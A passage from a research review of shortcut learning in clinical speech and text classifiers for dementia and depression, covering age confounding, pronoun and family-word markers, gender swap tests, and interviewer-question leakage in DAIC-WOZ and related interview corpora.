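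Shimmer, which measures small irregularities in loudness that make a voice sound rough, reversed direction in the negative stories.

| | Controls | Depressed people |
|---|---|---|
| Aachen | 12.7 | 14.7 |
| Oldenburg | 16.9 | 14.7 |

A model that learned in Aachen to treat high shimmer as a sign of depression would tend to flag healthy people in Oldenburg. When Menne and colleagues trained a model on the Aachen recordings and tested it in Oldenburg, it detected 19 of the 20 depressed people but also flagged 13 of the 19 controls. They attribute the reversal in shimmer to recording conditions, since the two sites used different tablets. Ageing may also have contributed, because the Oldenburg controls were 16 years older than those in Aachen.

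### Unequal errors above age 80

The clearest age gap in a large dementia dataset is among the oldest speakers. *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge* (Zolnoori, Azadmaleki and colleagues, 2025) describes SpeechCARE, which uses a person's voice, transcript and age to distinguish healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The study used recordings of 2,058 people aged 46 to 99, including 412 for testing.

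The team compared demographic groups by equality of opportunity, which is based on the share of ill people a model detects, and by average odds, which also counts false positives. They found significant differences only for people over 80. Changes to training, such as adding altered copies of some recordings, improved equality of opportunity for this group by only about 5%.

The exception is important because people over 80 made up 35% of the participants and have the highest risk of dementia. A test on ADReSS could not have revealed it, because that dataset includes nobody over 80. The finding of no gap at younger ages is less certain, because only 12% of the participants were 65 or younger, which would be about 50 people in the test set.

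Dementia may be harder to recognise in very old people, whose speech would have changed even without dementia, so these results don't show that SpeechCARE uses age as a shortcut.

### Testing for an age shortcut with ShorT

Brown and colleagues designed the X-ray experiments described earlier to separate these explanations, using a method called shortcut testing (ShorT). In the main experiment, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs.

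1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. Both use the same internal states.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a factor, λ. A positive λ makes the shared part of the network encode more about age, and a negative λ makes it encode less. With λ at zero, the network learns only about the disease.
3. Repeat this for many values of λ. Brown and colleagues used 25 values and trained five networks with each, which gave 125 models.
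4. Freeze each network and train a probe to predict age from its internal states. The smaller the probe's average error in years, the more the network encodes about age.
5. Measure how much each model's sensitivity and false positive rate change with the patient's age.
6. Calculate the rank correlation between the amount of age information and the inequality of the errors.

In step 2, each update to the shared weights θ has the form

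$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{age}}\right)$$

where the L terms measure the errors in predicting disease and age, and η sets the size of the update. For step 5, the team fitted one logistic regression of the model's decisions on age for ill patients and another for healthy ones. They averaged the sizes of the two slopes to get a measure called separation. A separation of 0.01 means that performance changes by roughly 10% per decade of age.

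If a model uses age as a shortcut, its errors should become more unequal as it encodes more about age. The table gives the correlation between the two for three versions of the training data. A positive value indicates a shortcut.

| Training data | Average age gap between ill and healthy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | 0.22 (p = 0.02) |
| Biased | 11 years | 0.67 (p < 0.001) |
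| Balanced | close to zero | −0.12 (p = 0.22) |

The test worked as intended, since the correlation was strongest where the researchers had created a shortcut and absent where they had removed the age gap. It also detected a shortcut in the original data, where an age gap of only three years was enough to produce one.

A correlation could also arise because suppressing age information made some models worse at detecting the disease, and a model that has learned little may make similar errors at every age. Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding models whose area under the ROC curve was below 0.8. They caution that ShorT shows whether a shortcut is present, but not how large its effect is.

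ShorT's published tests use X-rays and photographs of skin. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) discusses ShorT alongside later methods for finding shortcuts, which also work on medical images. No published study seems to apply ShorT to speech or transcripts.

Adapting the X-ray method to language would be simple in principle, because a language model such as BERT can have a second output for age. The main obstacle is that the test sets are small. ADReSS has 24 ill and 24 healthy test speakers, while the main X-ray experiment used 17,723 test images. If the ages in each ADReSS group have a standard deviation of 7 years and the model is right for 80% of people, each slope in step 5 would have a standard error of about 0.07. Separation averaged only 0.04 in the biased X-ray models whose age probes were wrong by about nine years on average, so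 chance could easily hide an effect of that size. A dataset as large as SpeechCARE's would be a better first choice.

### Matching, regression and lost signal

Matching patients and controls by age made the X-ray models' errors more equal without reducing their accuracy; the area under the curve was 0.88 with and without matching. Speech datasets are much smaller, so discarding people to match ages is a greater loss. The effect of the three-year gap also suggests that five-year age bands, like those in ADReSS, may be too wide to rule out a shortcut.

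Regression adjusts for age without excluding any participants. Researchers estimate how a feature changes with age, then subtract the value expected at each person's age. This can remove signs of disease if the patients are older than the controls.

Suppose a study counts vague words such as "thing" in 80 people's picture descriptions. The study includes 30 healthy and 10 ill people aged 65, and 10 healthy and 30 ill people aged 75. Suppose also that ageing from 65 to 75 adds two vague words, illness adds four, and individual counts vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the group averages before and after two kinds of correction.

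| | Healthy and ill at 65 | Healthy and ill at 75 | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 2 and 6 | 4 and 8 | 0.95 |
| Age effect estimated from healthy people | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 | 0.92 |
| Age effect estimated from everyone | −1 and 3 | −3 and 1 | 0.83 |

The average count across everyone is 3 at age 65 and 7 at age 75. A regression on the whole sample therefore estimates that ageing adds four words, when it adds only two. The other two appear because more of the 75-year-olds are ill, so subtracting all four removes part of the effect of the disease. With a cut-off of zero, the corrected count would miss 31% of the ill people aged 75.

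Estimating the age effect from healthy people avoids this mistake, but the area under the curve still falls slightly. Piccininni, Rohmann and colleagues (2022), in *Should Cognitive Screening Tests Be Corrected for Age and Education?*, explain why. In their model, a test score X depends on age A, education E and impairment D, which is 1 for impaired people and 0 for others:

$$X = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 E + \beta_3 D + \varepsilon$$

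Here ε is random variation with standard deviation σ. The usual correction subtracts the score expected of a healthy person with the same age and education, and divides by σ:

$$Z = \frac{X - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 E)}{\sigma}$$

After the correction, only the effect of impairment, β₃, separates ill from healthy people. The raw score also contained some information about age and education, which are risk factors, and the correction removes it. Using estimates from 198 people aged 60 or over, Piccininni and colleagues calculated that the correction lowers the area under the curve by 0.017, from about 0.87 to 0.85. Almost all of this loss came from education, because age hardly affected scores in that sample. If age and education changed the scores without affecting the risk of impairment, correcting for them would remove noise and improve detection.

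*Age-Correction of Test Scores Reduces the Validity of Mild Cognitive Impairment* reports a similar loss of accuracy in predicting who will develop dementia within three years. Piccininni and colleagues conclude that correction is generally hard to justify. Their argument is strongest when age predicts impairment as well in the clinic as it does in the data. In the invented example, the raw count does better because recruitment produced three times as many ill people as healthy ones at 75, and three times as many healthy people as ill ones at 65. Its advantage would shrink in a population where risk rises less steeply with age.

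The raw count is also more likely to wrongly flag healthy people if they are older. With a cut-off of five vague words, it would flag 7% of healthy people at 65 and 31% at 75. After an age correction based on healthy people, a cut-off of two would flag 16% at both ages. Equal rates are probably worth the small loss in the area under the curve for a classifier meant to detect signs of disease in language, especially since a clinician can add the risk due to age separately.

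Correcting for other variables carries the same danger. Menne and colleagues adjusted their speech features for age and education, using a regression fitted to all the Aachen participants. The depressed and healthy participants had the same average age, so the age correction should have done little harm. But the depressed participants had nearly two years less education, so the regression could have attributed some effects of depression to education. The area under the curve in Oldenburg fell from 0.63 to 0.59 after the adjustment, although with 39 people a difference that small could be due to chance.

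### The age-only baseline

The simplest check is to train a model on age alone and test it on the same people as the language model. In the invented example, labelling everyone aged 75 as ill would be 75% accurate, the same as the vague-word count after the faulty correction.

Menne and colleagues report such a baseline, using age, sex and years of education. Its area under the curve in Oldenburg was 0.67, slightly higher than the speech model's 0.63. Since the Aachen groups had the same average age, the baseline probably relied more on education than on age. The 95% intervals are wide (0.50 to 0.84 for the baseline and 0.52 to 0.75 for speech), so the ranking is uncertain, but the experiment provides no evidence that speech was more useful than age, sex and education.

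SpeechCARE reached an F1 of 71% using voice and transcript together, compared with 56% for a baseline that used only age, sex and education. Zolnoori and colleagues used a version of F1 that equals accuracy when each person has one diagnosis. Since 55% of the participants were healthy, labelling everyone healthy would have scored 55%, hardly worse than the baseline. This suggests that SpeechCARE's performance doesn't come mainly from demographic differences.

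Adding age to the voice and transcript raised F1 from 70.5% to 72.1%, or about seven more people classified correctly out of 412. The gain may be small because age adds little to the evidence from speech, or because the model had already inferred age from the voice. A probe for age could help distinguish these explanations.

Beating an age-only baseline shows that a model uses something besides age, but it may still be using age as well. A stricter test compares each patient only with controls of nearly the same age, so that age alone would do no better than guessing. In the invented example, the raw vague-word count ranks the patient higher in 92% of these pairs, compared with 95% of all pairs.

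## Pronouns and family words

Researchers usually record a speaker's age and sex, so they can check how much of a model's score those variables explain. A pronoun or a word such as "husband" is harder to interpret because people use it for several reasons. "She" might replace a noun that a person with dementia can't find, or a man might use it to refer to his wife.

### Pronouns in dementia

People with Alzheimer's disease often have trouble finding nouns, and a pronoun is an easy substitute. A healthy speaker might say of the Cookie Theft picture, "The mother is washing the dishes and the boy is reaching for the cookie jar." This sentence has five nouns and no pronouns. "She's washing the dishes and he's reaching for that" has one noun and three pronouns, so its pronoun-to-noun ratio is 3. *Beyond surface form* (Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues, 2025) mentions this ratio as a typical feature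 in dementia classifiers.

Lima and colleagues analyzed their dementia classifier with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. As expected, frequent pronouns raised the predicted probability of dementia, especially impersonal ones such as "it" and "that".

In studies that follow the same people over time, a patient's sex can't explain changes in that patient's language. *Connected speech as a marker of disease progression in autopsy-proven Alzheimer's disease* looked for language measures that worsened in most patients between mild cognitive impairment and mild Alzheimer's disease, and the proportion of pronouns was one of them. However, some measures will worsen by chance if researchers screen enough of them.

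Other results are less consistent. *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025) describes the findings on nouns, verbs and pronouns in people with word-finding difficulty as mixed. Bittner, Frankenberg and Schröder (2022), in *Changes in Pronoun Use a Decade before Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer’s Dementia*, note that most studies report more pronouns in Alzheimer's disease but some report no relevant change. They attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the speaking task and in which pronouns researchers count. Including "I" and "you" makes the measure less precise, because speakers don't use these words to replace nouns they can't find.

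Bittner and colleagues analysed interviews in which 12 German speakers talked about their childhood and youth. About a decade later, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in five of them and mild cognitive impairment in a sixth. The other six stayed healthy, and the team matched each of them to one of the first six by age, sex, education and dialect region. The two groups used nouns and pronouns in almost the same proportions (p = 0.93), so the interviews showed no sign that pronouns were replacing nouns at this stage.

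Healthy speakers and those who later became ill used different kinds of pronouns. Spoken German has a second set of words for "he" and "she", *der* and *die*, which can suggest emotional distance from the person. The healthy speakers tended to use the ordinary *er* and *sie* for family members, while those who later became ill preferred *der* and *die*. The speakers who later became ill also used the impersonal *man* ("one") less often, 113 times in 2,100 pronouns compared with 196. Bittner and colleagues suggest that the early problem is judging what a listener needs to know rather than finding nouns.

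The p-values for these differences are too small because the tests treat the 2,100 pronouns in each group as independent. Those pronouns come from only six people, so one person's habits could account for much of a difference. If the result holds in a larger sample, deleting every mention of family to prevent shortcuts would also remove the early sign of disease, which was in how people referred to their relatives.

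A classifier may work without the speaker's own pronouns. Phelps and colleagues had a large language model rewrite the ADReSS descriptions as summaries or lists of scenes, which changed the wording but kept most of the meaning, and then trained BERT on the rewritten texts. With the best rewriting methods, macro F1 stayed within about 0.1 of the result for the original texts. But with 48 test speakers, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to about five people, so pronouns could still have helped.

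### "I" in depression

The best-known pronoun finding in depression is that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Psychologists usually explain this by self-focused attention, a preoccupation with one's own thoughts and feelings. In *Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns*, Stade, Ungar and colleagues tested the finding on 486 people in Philadelphia, 228 of whom were in a major depressive episode. Interviewers asked about recent problems in areas such as family, romantic relationships and work, and rated each person's depression and anxiety from 0 to 8. The team used LIWC, a program that calculates what share of a person's words fall into categories such as pronouns, family or sadness.

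With age and sex held constant, the standardised coefficient linking "I" words to the severity of depression was 0.24 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.32). It fell to 0.17 when the team also held anxiety constant. Such a coefficient can be read like a correlation, so "I" words account for about 6% of the variation in severity, or 3% after the adjustment for anxiety. If severity and word use both follow normal distributions with correlation r, the chance that the more depressed of two random people also uses more "I" words is

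$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For r = 0.24, this is 58%, compared with 50% if there were no link. A 2017 meta-analysis of 21 samples (3,758 people) by Edwards and Holtzman found a correlation of only 0.13, which corresponds to 54%.

"I" words may also be a sign of distress in general. When Stade and colleagues used diagnoses instead of severity ratings, depression had no significant link with pronouns after they controlled for a diagnosis of anxiety. *Neural correlates of depression-related smartphone language use in adolescents* likewise reports that first-person pronouns were significantly linked to depressive symptoms (coefficient 0.19) but not to a diagnosis of major depression. The coefficient for diagnosis was larger (0.25) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.115), so this isn't good evidence that diagnosed adolescents use these words at a normal rate.

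Sex can confound the link between "I" words and psychiatric symptoms. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* studied children and adolescents and found that users with psychiatric symptoms used more "I" words, and that girls used more "I" words than boys. Stade and colleagues adjusted for sex, so confounding by sex is unlikely to explain their result. They report very similar results without the adjustment.

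### Where the link with "I" breaks down

The strongest evidence that "I" words are not a universal marker of depression comes from *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024). The study covered the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half White, with similar ages and proportions of women in each group. Participants reported their depression on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire similar to the PHQ-8. White participants with higher depression scores used more "I" words, but there was no such relationship among Black participants. "I" use varied by about the same amount in both groups, so a lack of variation among Black participants doesn't explain the result.

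The team also trained separate models on each group, using similar amounts of text. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported depression.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black participants' posts did not improve predictions for Black participants, so unrepresentative training data can't fully explain the problem. Black participants also used more "I" words overall. Other things being equal, a model that treats these words as evidence of depression would overestimate depression in Black users.

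De Freitas (2024) replies in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that the result may reflect the fact that Facebook posts are public, since people who face prejudice may keep expressions of mental illness for more private settings. Stade and colleagues' interviews were private, and 26% of their participants (about 126 people) were Black, so repeating the analysis on that sample would help test this explanation.

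Pronoun use also differs between languages. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* reports that "I" words were not important in its model. It suggests that depressed users often leave out the subject of a sentence, and that Chinese speakers sometimes use first-person pronouns to express closeness to the listener rather than to refer to themselves.

In Romanian, the verb ending often makes "I" unnecessary. Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder*, compared 62 Romanian patients with 43 controls. Both groups used the first-person singular far more than the plural. "We" words made up a median of 0.14% of the patients' words and 0.54% of the controls' (p = 0.019). "I" words made up 5.15% and 5.59%, a difference that was not significant. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that depressed people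 mostly used the first-person plural and not the singular.

Even the difference in "we" is hard to attribute to depression, because the team adjusted for sex and education but not for age. The patients had a median age of 54 and 12 years of education, compared with 35 and 16 for the controls.

The topic people were asked to talk about may explain some of the disagreement. Trifu and colleagues asked about something pleasant, while Stade and colleagues, who found a clear link, asked about problems. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, asked for both good and bad memories and found that students with symptoms used more "I" words only when recalling bad ones. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* also links depressive symptoms to the language of negative personal stories but not positive ones.

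Distress doesn't always increase the use of "I". *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity* (Ren, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Ireland, Adams and Farrell of health workers who posted on Reddit during the pandemic. The workers used fewer "I" words at the pandemic's peak, which Ireland and colleagues interpreted as the workers distancing themselves from traumatic events. The study looked at people under stress, not patients with diagnosed depression, so it doesn't directly contradict the interview findings.

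Ren and colleagues tested whether the context of "I" is more informative than its frequency. They used messages that 94 people had sent to online therapists to predict whether each person scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. A model that used only the frequency of "I" words had an area under the ROC curve of 0.40, worse than guessing. A model that used BERT's internal representations of the same words, which also reflect the surrounding text, reached 0.64. The surrounding text can capture the difference in meaning between "I feel like I have no control" and "I played basketball", which a word count misses.

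The test messages came from the same people as the training messages, but later in their treatment, so 0.64 probably overstates how well the second model would work on new patients.

The word "I" is a plausible but weak marker of distress in English speakers who are talking about their problems. A classifier that uses it for other populations or tasks needs separate evidence for each.

### Other reasons to say "she" or "husband"

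Sex and partnership are the most obvious alternative explanation. Someone who says "My husband does the driving" is probably a woman with a living partner. In DAIC-WOZ, where the depression label is more common among women, a model could learn to use "husband" as evidence of depression. "She does the driving" reveals less about the speaker, because a man could be talking about his wife or a woman about her daughter. Balancing the data by sex doesn't fully solve the problem, since "husband" can still predict the diagnosis among women, as it did in the invented dataset of 400 people.

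Widowhood, the earlier example of a proxy, changes what pronouns and family words indicate. "My husband and I walk every morning" and "My husband died in March" each mention a husband once, so a program that only counts words can't distinguish them, but a model such as BERT can. "She always did the cooking" could identify a widower in the same way. Bereavement can also bring on depression, and then a sentence that reveals it points to a real risk factor, but still not to an effect of depression on language. Such a sentence is also a clue to age, because older people are more often widowed.

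In a study with many widowed patients, the phrase "my husband" might predict health. Recruitment could reverse this pattern. If a memory clinic asks patients to bring someone who knows them well, it may see fewer people who live alone, and the phrase could then predict dementia.

Living alone can also affect pronouns, because people say "we went to the coast" only if they went with someone. This effect is hard to separate from that of depression. *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, found 31 LIWC word categories significantly associated with loneliness, 27 of which were also associated with depression.

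Many of these words appear in a picture description because of what the picture shows. The Cookie Theft picture shows a mother, a boy and a girl, so both men and women will say "She isn't looking at the sink", and "she" reveals little about the speaker's sex or partner. "She" could still be a marker of dementia if the speaker never makes clear whether it means the mother or the girl, but it is ordinary English after "the mother". "Husband" has no obvious place in the description, but a speaker might digress and say "My husband would have turned that tap off." Digressing could be a sign of dementia, but whether a speaker mentions a husband also depends on whether they have one.

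An interviewer's questions can also prompt family words. Someone asked about difficulties at home might reply, "My husband lost his job, and my sister's worried. She calls every day." If interviewers ask patients more follow-up questions about their families than they ask controls, "husband" and "she" will be more common in the patients' transcripts as an artefact of the interview.

### What researchers have measured about family words

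Clinical language classifiers may use family words as a shortcut to sex or marital status, but this is inferred from how people use these words and has not been shown experimentally. The closest measurement comes from Lima and colleagues, who found that cognitively normal participants used more family words in their Cookie Theft descriptions. They suggest that these speakers gave more detail and inferred more about the scene. To call the woman "the mother", a speaker has to work out how the people in the drawing are related. On this interpretation, family words reflect the speaker's cognition, which supports treating them as a marker rather than a shortcut.

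Results from depression interviews are also inconclusive. Stade and colleagues asked all participants about family and romantic relationships, but did not list family words among the categories significantly linked to depression or anxiety. In Trifu and colleagues' data, family words made up a median of 0.51% of patients' words and 0.27% of controls', but the difference was not significant.

These totals could hide a shortcut because LIWC puts all family words in one category. If a sample had more women among the patients than among the controls, the patients would say "husband" more and "wife" less, and the total might not change. A better study would count the two words separately, compare patients and controls of the same sex and marital status, and test whether changing the words alters the model's output.

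### The swap test

That last step is a swap test, which is one kind of invariance test. Researchers take a text, exchange the words that indicate sex and leave everything else as it was. "My husband makes dinner, and he worries about me" becomes "My wife makes dinner, and she worries about me." They then run the model on both versions. If f(x) is the predicted probability of disease for the original and f(x′) for the swapped version, the effect of the swap is

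$$\Delta = f(x') - f(x)$$

The average of Δ over many texts shows whether the swap tends to raise or lower the prediction. Researchers also need the average absolute value of Δ. If the swap raises one prediction by 0.10 and lowers another by 0.10, the average change is zero, although the swap changed both predictions. A third measure is the number of diagnoses that change because the probability crosses the cut-off.

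Gendered words can be hard to swap correctly. For example, "her" becomes "him" in "I called her" but "his" in "her sister called". Names and titles may also need to change. Using a language model to make the changes can introduce new errors. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that swaps the gendered words in novels, reports that ChatGPT changed the sex of a dog in one sentence but left a Finnish woman who cooked breakfast as a woman. It recommends against simply prompting a language model, because the model's gender biases can affect which words it changes.

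Some swaps require other changes to the story. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a man who writes, "My wife said she was feeling exhausted from the pregnancy." If the narrator becomes a woman and the wife a husband, the husband can't be pregnant, so the correct version is "I said I was feeling exhausted from the pregnancy." This removes "she" and adds "I" twice. A depression classifier that treats "I" as a marker might then change its output even if it did not use the speaker's sex.

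### Gender bias in word embeddings

*The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (Sogancioglu and Kaya, 2022) used a swap test to investigate the source of a classifier's sensitivity to pronouns. Word embeddings are the numbers that represent each word. A program learns them from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. A classifier that starts from embeddings may therefore associate depression with one sex before it is trained on any clinical data.

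To measure this, they took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and found the main direction g that the differences had in common. They then calculated how closely a set D of depression-related words, such as "depressed" and "anxiety", lined up with that direction:

$$\text{direct bias} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w\in D}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|$$

A score of zero means the words lean towards neither sex. The four sets of embeddings scored between 0.02 and 0.09. Depression words leaned towards women in embeddings trained on news or on Wikipedia and books, but towards men in embeddings trained on medical papers or hospital notes.

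Sogancioglu and Kaya next trained classifiers on hospital notes that experts had labelled for depression. The training set was balanced, with 90 notes for each combination of sex and label. They then tested the classifiers on the 312 remaining notes and on copies with the patient's pronouns swapped. Despite the balanced training set, swapping the pronouns changed the diagnosis for between 10 and 30 of the 312 notes, depending on the model.

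They also tried removing the pronouns from the training notes, or replacing them with neutral ones, and training on both the original notes and swapped copies. The table shows the results for a support vector machine, one type of classifier. Each figure compares the shares of depressed male and female patients that the classifier missed, dividing the smaller share by the larger, so equal shares give 1. The male and female test notes differed only in their pronouns, so any departure from 1 is due to the pronouns.

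| Source of the embeddings | Original training notes | Pronouns removed or neutral | Original and swapped notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Wikipedia and books | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Medical papers | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Hospital notes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Removing the pronouns from the training data widened the gap in all four cases. The test notes still contained "he" and "she", and a classifier trained without these words could not learn that they were irrelevant, so its response to them depended on the embeddings. Across three types of classifier and four sets of embeddings, the model missed fewer cases in the sex that the embeddings favoured in ten of twelve comparisons, and the other two showed no gap. This is good evidence that the embeddings were a source of the bias. However, the embeddings with the highest direct bias score did not produce the largest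 gaps, so the score is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

Training on both versions of the notes worked better. It brought the ratio closer to 1 in nine of the twelve comparisons, left it unchanged in one and moved it further from 1 in two. Macro F1 changed by no more than 0.04. The ratio can hide remaining sensitivity to gendered words, because a model that misses five patients only in their female versions and five others only in their male versions would still have a ratio of 1. Counting the changed diagnoses again after this training would reveal such cases.

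Swapping gendered words is less suitable for interviews, where patients call themselves "I" and "she" means someone else. In a hospital note, "she" usually means the patient, so changing it to "he" changes the patient's apparent sex. Sogancioglu and Kaya warn that swapping may not work well on text that people write about themselves, where information about sex is spread throughout.

### Swap tests on large language models

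Recent swap tests on large language models mostly use written cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tests models' advice on how urgently patients need care. It instructs a language model to swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", and pairs such as "wife" and "husband", while keeping the medical content. The swapped texts therefore need checking for the kind of error that *Matriarchy Classics* describes.

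*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) examines how models prioritise emergency patients. Its main test changes the patient's sex and first name, and leaves out cases such as pregnancy or prostate problems, where changing the sex would make no medical sense. A narrower test changes the stated sex and pronouns but keeps the name. A second narrower test replaces the name with another typical of the same sex and race, such as "Aaliyah" for "Keisha".

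The name change is a useful control because any edit can change a model's output. Suppose that swapping the sex changes 8% of a model's decisions, but replacing one woman's name with another changes 6%. Most of the 8% could then be due to general instability rather than sex. Large language models can also give different answers to identical text, so researchers should run the original text more than once. Sogancioglu and Kaya's 10 to 30 changed diagnoses would be easier to interpret if we knew how many diagnoses changed after an equally small edit unrelated to sex.

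These studies test how models respond when a case description states the patient's sex. They are weak evidence about classifiers that infer a diagnosis from a patient's own speech, where the sex is often unstated and the classifier is supposed to rely on how the patient speaks.

### What a swap leaves unchanged

Replacing "husband" with "wife" may not stop the model from treating the speaker as a woman if the topics and other words still resemble those of women in the training data. An unchanged prediction is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores sex. A changed prediction is also ambiguous, because the swap may have created a word combination that was rare in training.

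The swap also leaves life circumstances unchanged. "My husband died in March" becomes "My wife died in March", and a model that uses widowhood to predict illness can give the same result for both. A model that treats any mention of a spouse as a sign of health would also pass the test. Replacing "my husband" with "my neighbour" in "My husband drives me to the shops" would test more directly whether a model relies on mentions of a spouse, although it also changes how much support the speaker seems to have at home.

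The test suits picture descriptions even less. Changing "she" to "he" in a Cookie Theft description makes it inaccurate, because the person at the sink is a woman, and a model could reasonably treat an inaccurate description as a sign of dementia. The swap also leaves the pronoun-to-noun ratio unchanged. To check whether a classifier relies on that ratio, researchers would have to replace "she" with "the mother", which would supply a noun the speaker may have been unable to find.

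## When the model reads the task or the interviewer

Some of a classifier's input comes from the study rather than the speaker. If patients and controls get different questions or tasks, a model can use the difference to predict the diagnosis.

### How a follow-up question reveals the answer

Suppose an interviewer asks 100 people, 30 of them depressed, whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If someone says yes, the interviewer also asks, "Do you still go to therapy?"

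| | Asked about therapy | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 24 | 6 |
| Not depressed | 14 | 56 |

A model that sees only the interviewer's questions could label people as depressed whenever the therapy question appears, and it would be right for 80 of the 100. The first question doesn't help the model, because everyone gets it, but the follow-up reveals how the person answered the first.

The follow-up question, like a patient's mention of a therapist, mostly identifies people who already have a diagnosis, so the model would miss most undiagnosed cases.

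### Ellie's questions

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, were the first to demonstrate this problem in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. They trained two kinds of model, each once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's. The first was a Longformer, a BERT-like model that can process long documents. The second was a graph network, which links each interview to the words in it and ignores their order.

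They tested the models on the development set of 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. The number of people each model classified correctly can be calculated from its F1 scores.

| Model and input | Macro F1 | Correct, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, participants' words | 0.72 | 26 |
| Longformer, Ellie's words | 0.84 | 30 |
| Graph network, participants' words | 0.85 | 30 |
| Graph network, Ellie's words | 0.88 | 31 |
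| Both graph networks combined | 0.90 | 32 |

The combined version labels someone as depressed only if both networks do. It scored higher than any previously reported text-only system on this corpus, and Burdisso and colleagues present the result to show how much the shortcut can inflate scores.

The scores alone are modest evidence. For the graph network, Ellie's words outperform the participants' by only one person, and each score is the best of 100 combinations of training settings. Ellie's words are also easier to learn from. She uses 232 different words in the 107 training interviews, compared with 5,858 for the participants, so each of her phrases appears many times in the training data.

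More convincing evidence comes from which parts of the interview the models relied on. Ellie asks about past mental health problems in the second half. A Longformer trained only on her words from that half scored 0.84, the same as one trained on her words from the whole interview, while one trained on her words from the first half scored 0.60. For the participants' words, the difference between the halves was much smaller (0.73 and 0.67).

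The graph network also gives each word a probability of depression, which let the team mark where the words with the highest probabilities occur. In Ellie's speech, they cluster in a short stretch after the halfway point. In one interview, the network relied on just four of her questions and did not use "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" That pattern would make sense if the network had learned to use her follow-up questions, since Ellie can ask about a diagnosis whether or not the person has one.

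### Three corpora

Watawana and colleagues repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ and extended it to E-DAIC and ANDROIDS, again with a Longformer and a graph network. The table gives macro F1 for models trained on the participant's words and for models trained on the interviewer's. The ANDROIDS figures are averages from five-fold cross-validation, and the others come from the development sets.

| | Longformer, participant and interviewer | Graph network, participant and interviewer |
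|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 and 0.98 | 0.93 and 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 and 0.73 | 0.85 and 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 and 0.65 | 0.70 and 0.74 |

The gap on ANDROIDS is too large to be chance, since with 116 people an F1 of 0.98 means about two mistakes and 0.79 means about 24. The corpus's designers matched patients and controls by sex, age and education, but that can't remove a difference in what interviewers said to them. The size of the gap depends on the model, though. The graph network reached 0.93 from the participants' words, so the Longformer's 0.79 is partly due to how poorly it learned from them.

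In the DAIC-WOZ development set, each advantage for the interviewer's words again amounts to a difference of one person. The interviewer-only Longformer scored 0.73 here but 0.84 in the 2024 paper, which suggests that results on 35 interviews depend heavily on the details of training.

Watawana and colleagues also used the official test set of 47 interviews, 14 of them with depressed people. The Longformer's result reversed on this set, with an F1 of 0.68 from the participants' words and 0.53 from Ellie's. Each version wrongly flagged 5 of the 33 controls, but the participant-only model detected 7 of the depressed people and the interviewer-only model detected 3. The interviewer-only model therefore classified 31 people correctly, two fewer than if it had labelled everyone healthy.

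The graph network still did slightly better with Ellie's words on the test set (0.62 compared with 0.59), but both of its scores had fallen by 0.26. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that reads words in context, like the Longformer, may partly avoid the shortcut. This doesn't explain the results of the interviewer-only Longformer, which had only Ellie's prompts to use. The version that did best on 35 interviews may just have been partly lucky.

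On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participants'. The participant model did so poorly, with an F1 of 0.17 for the depressed group, that the comparison is weak evidence of which speaker's words are more informative.

The team used the graph network to identify which questions the scores depended on. In DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, the network relied mainly on "How do you cope with that?", "Do you still go to therapy?" and "Do you feel therapy is useful?" It made little use of other clinically relevant questions, such as those about symptoms or reasons for seeking help. In ANDROIDS, it relied mainly on questions about the person's family, work and past week.

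### What transcription may have added

A question about therapy could clearly reveal a diagnosis, but it is less obvious why a question about someone's family would. The way Watawana and colleagues obtained the interviewers' words may partly explain this.

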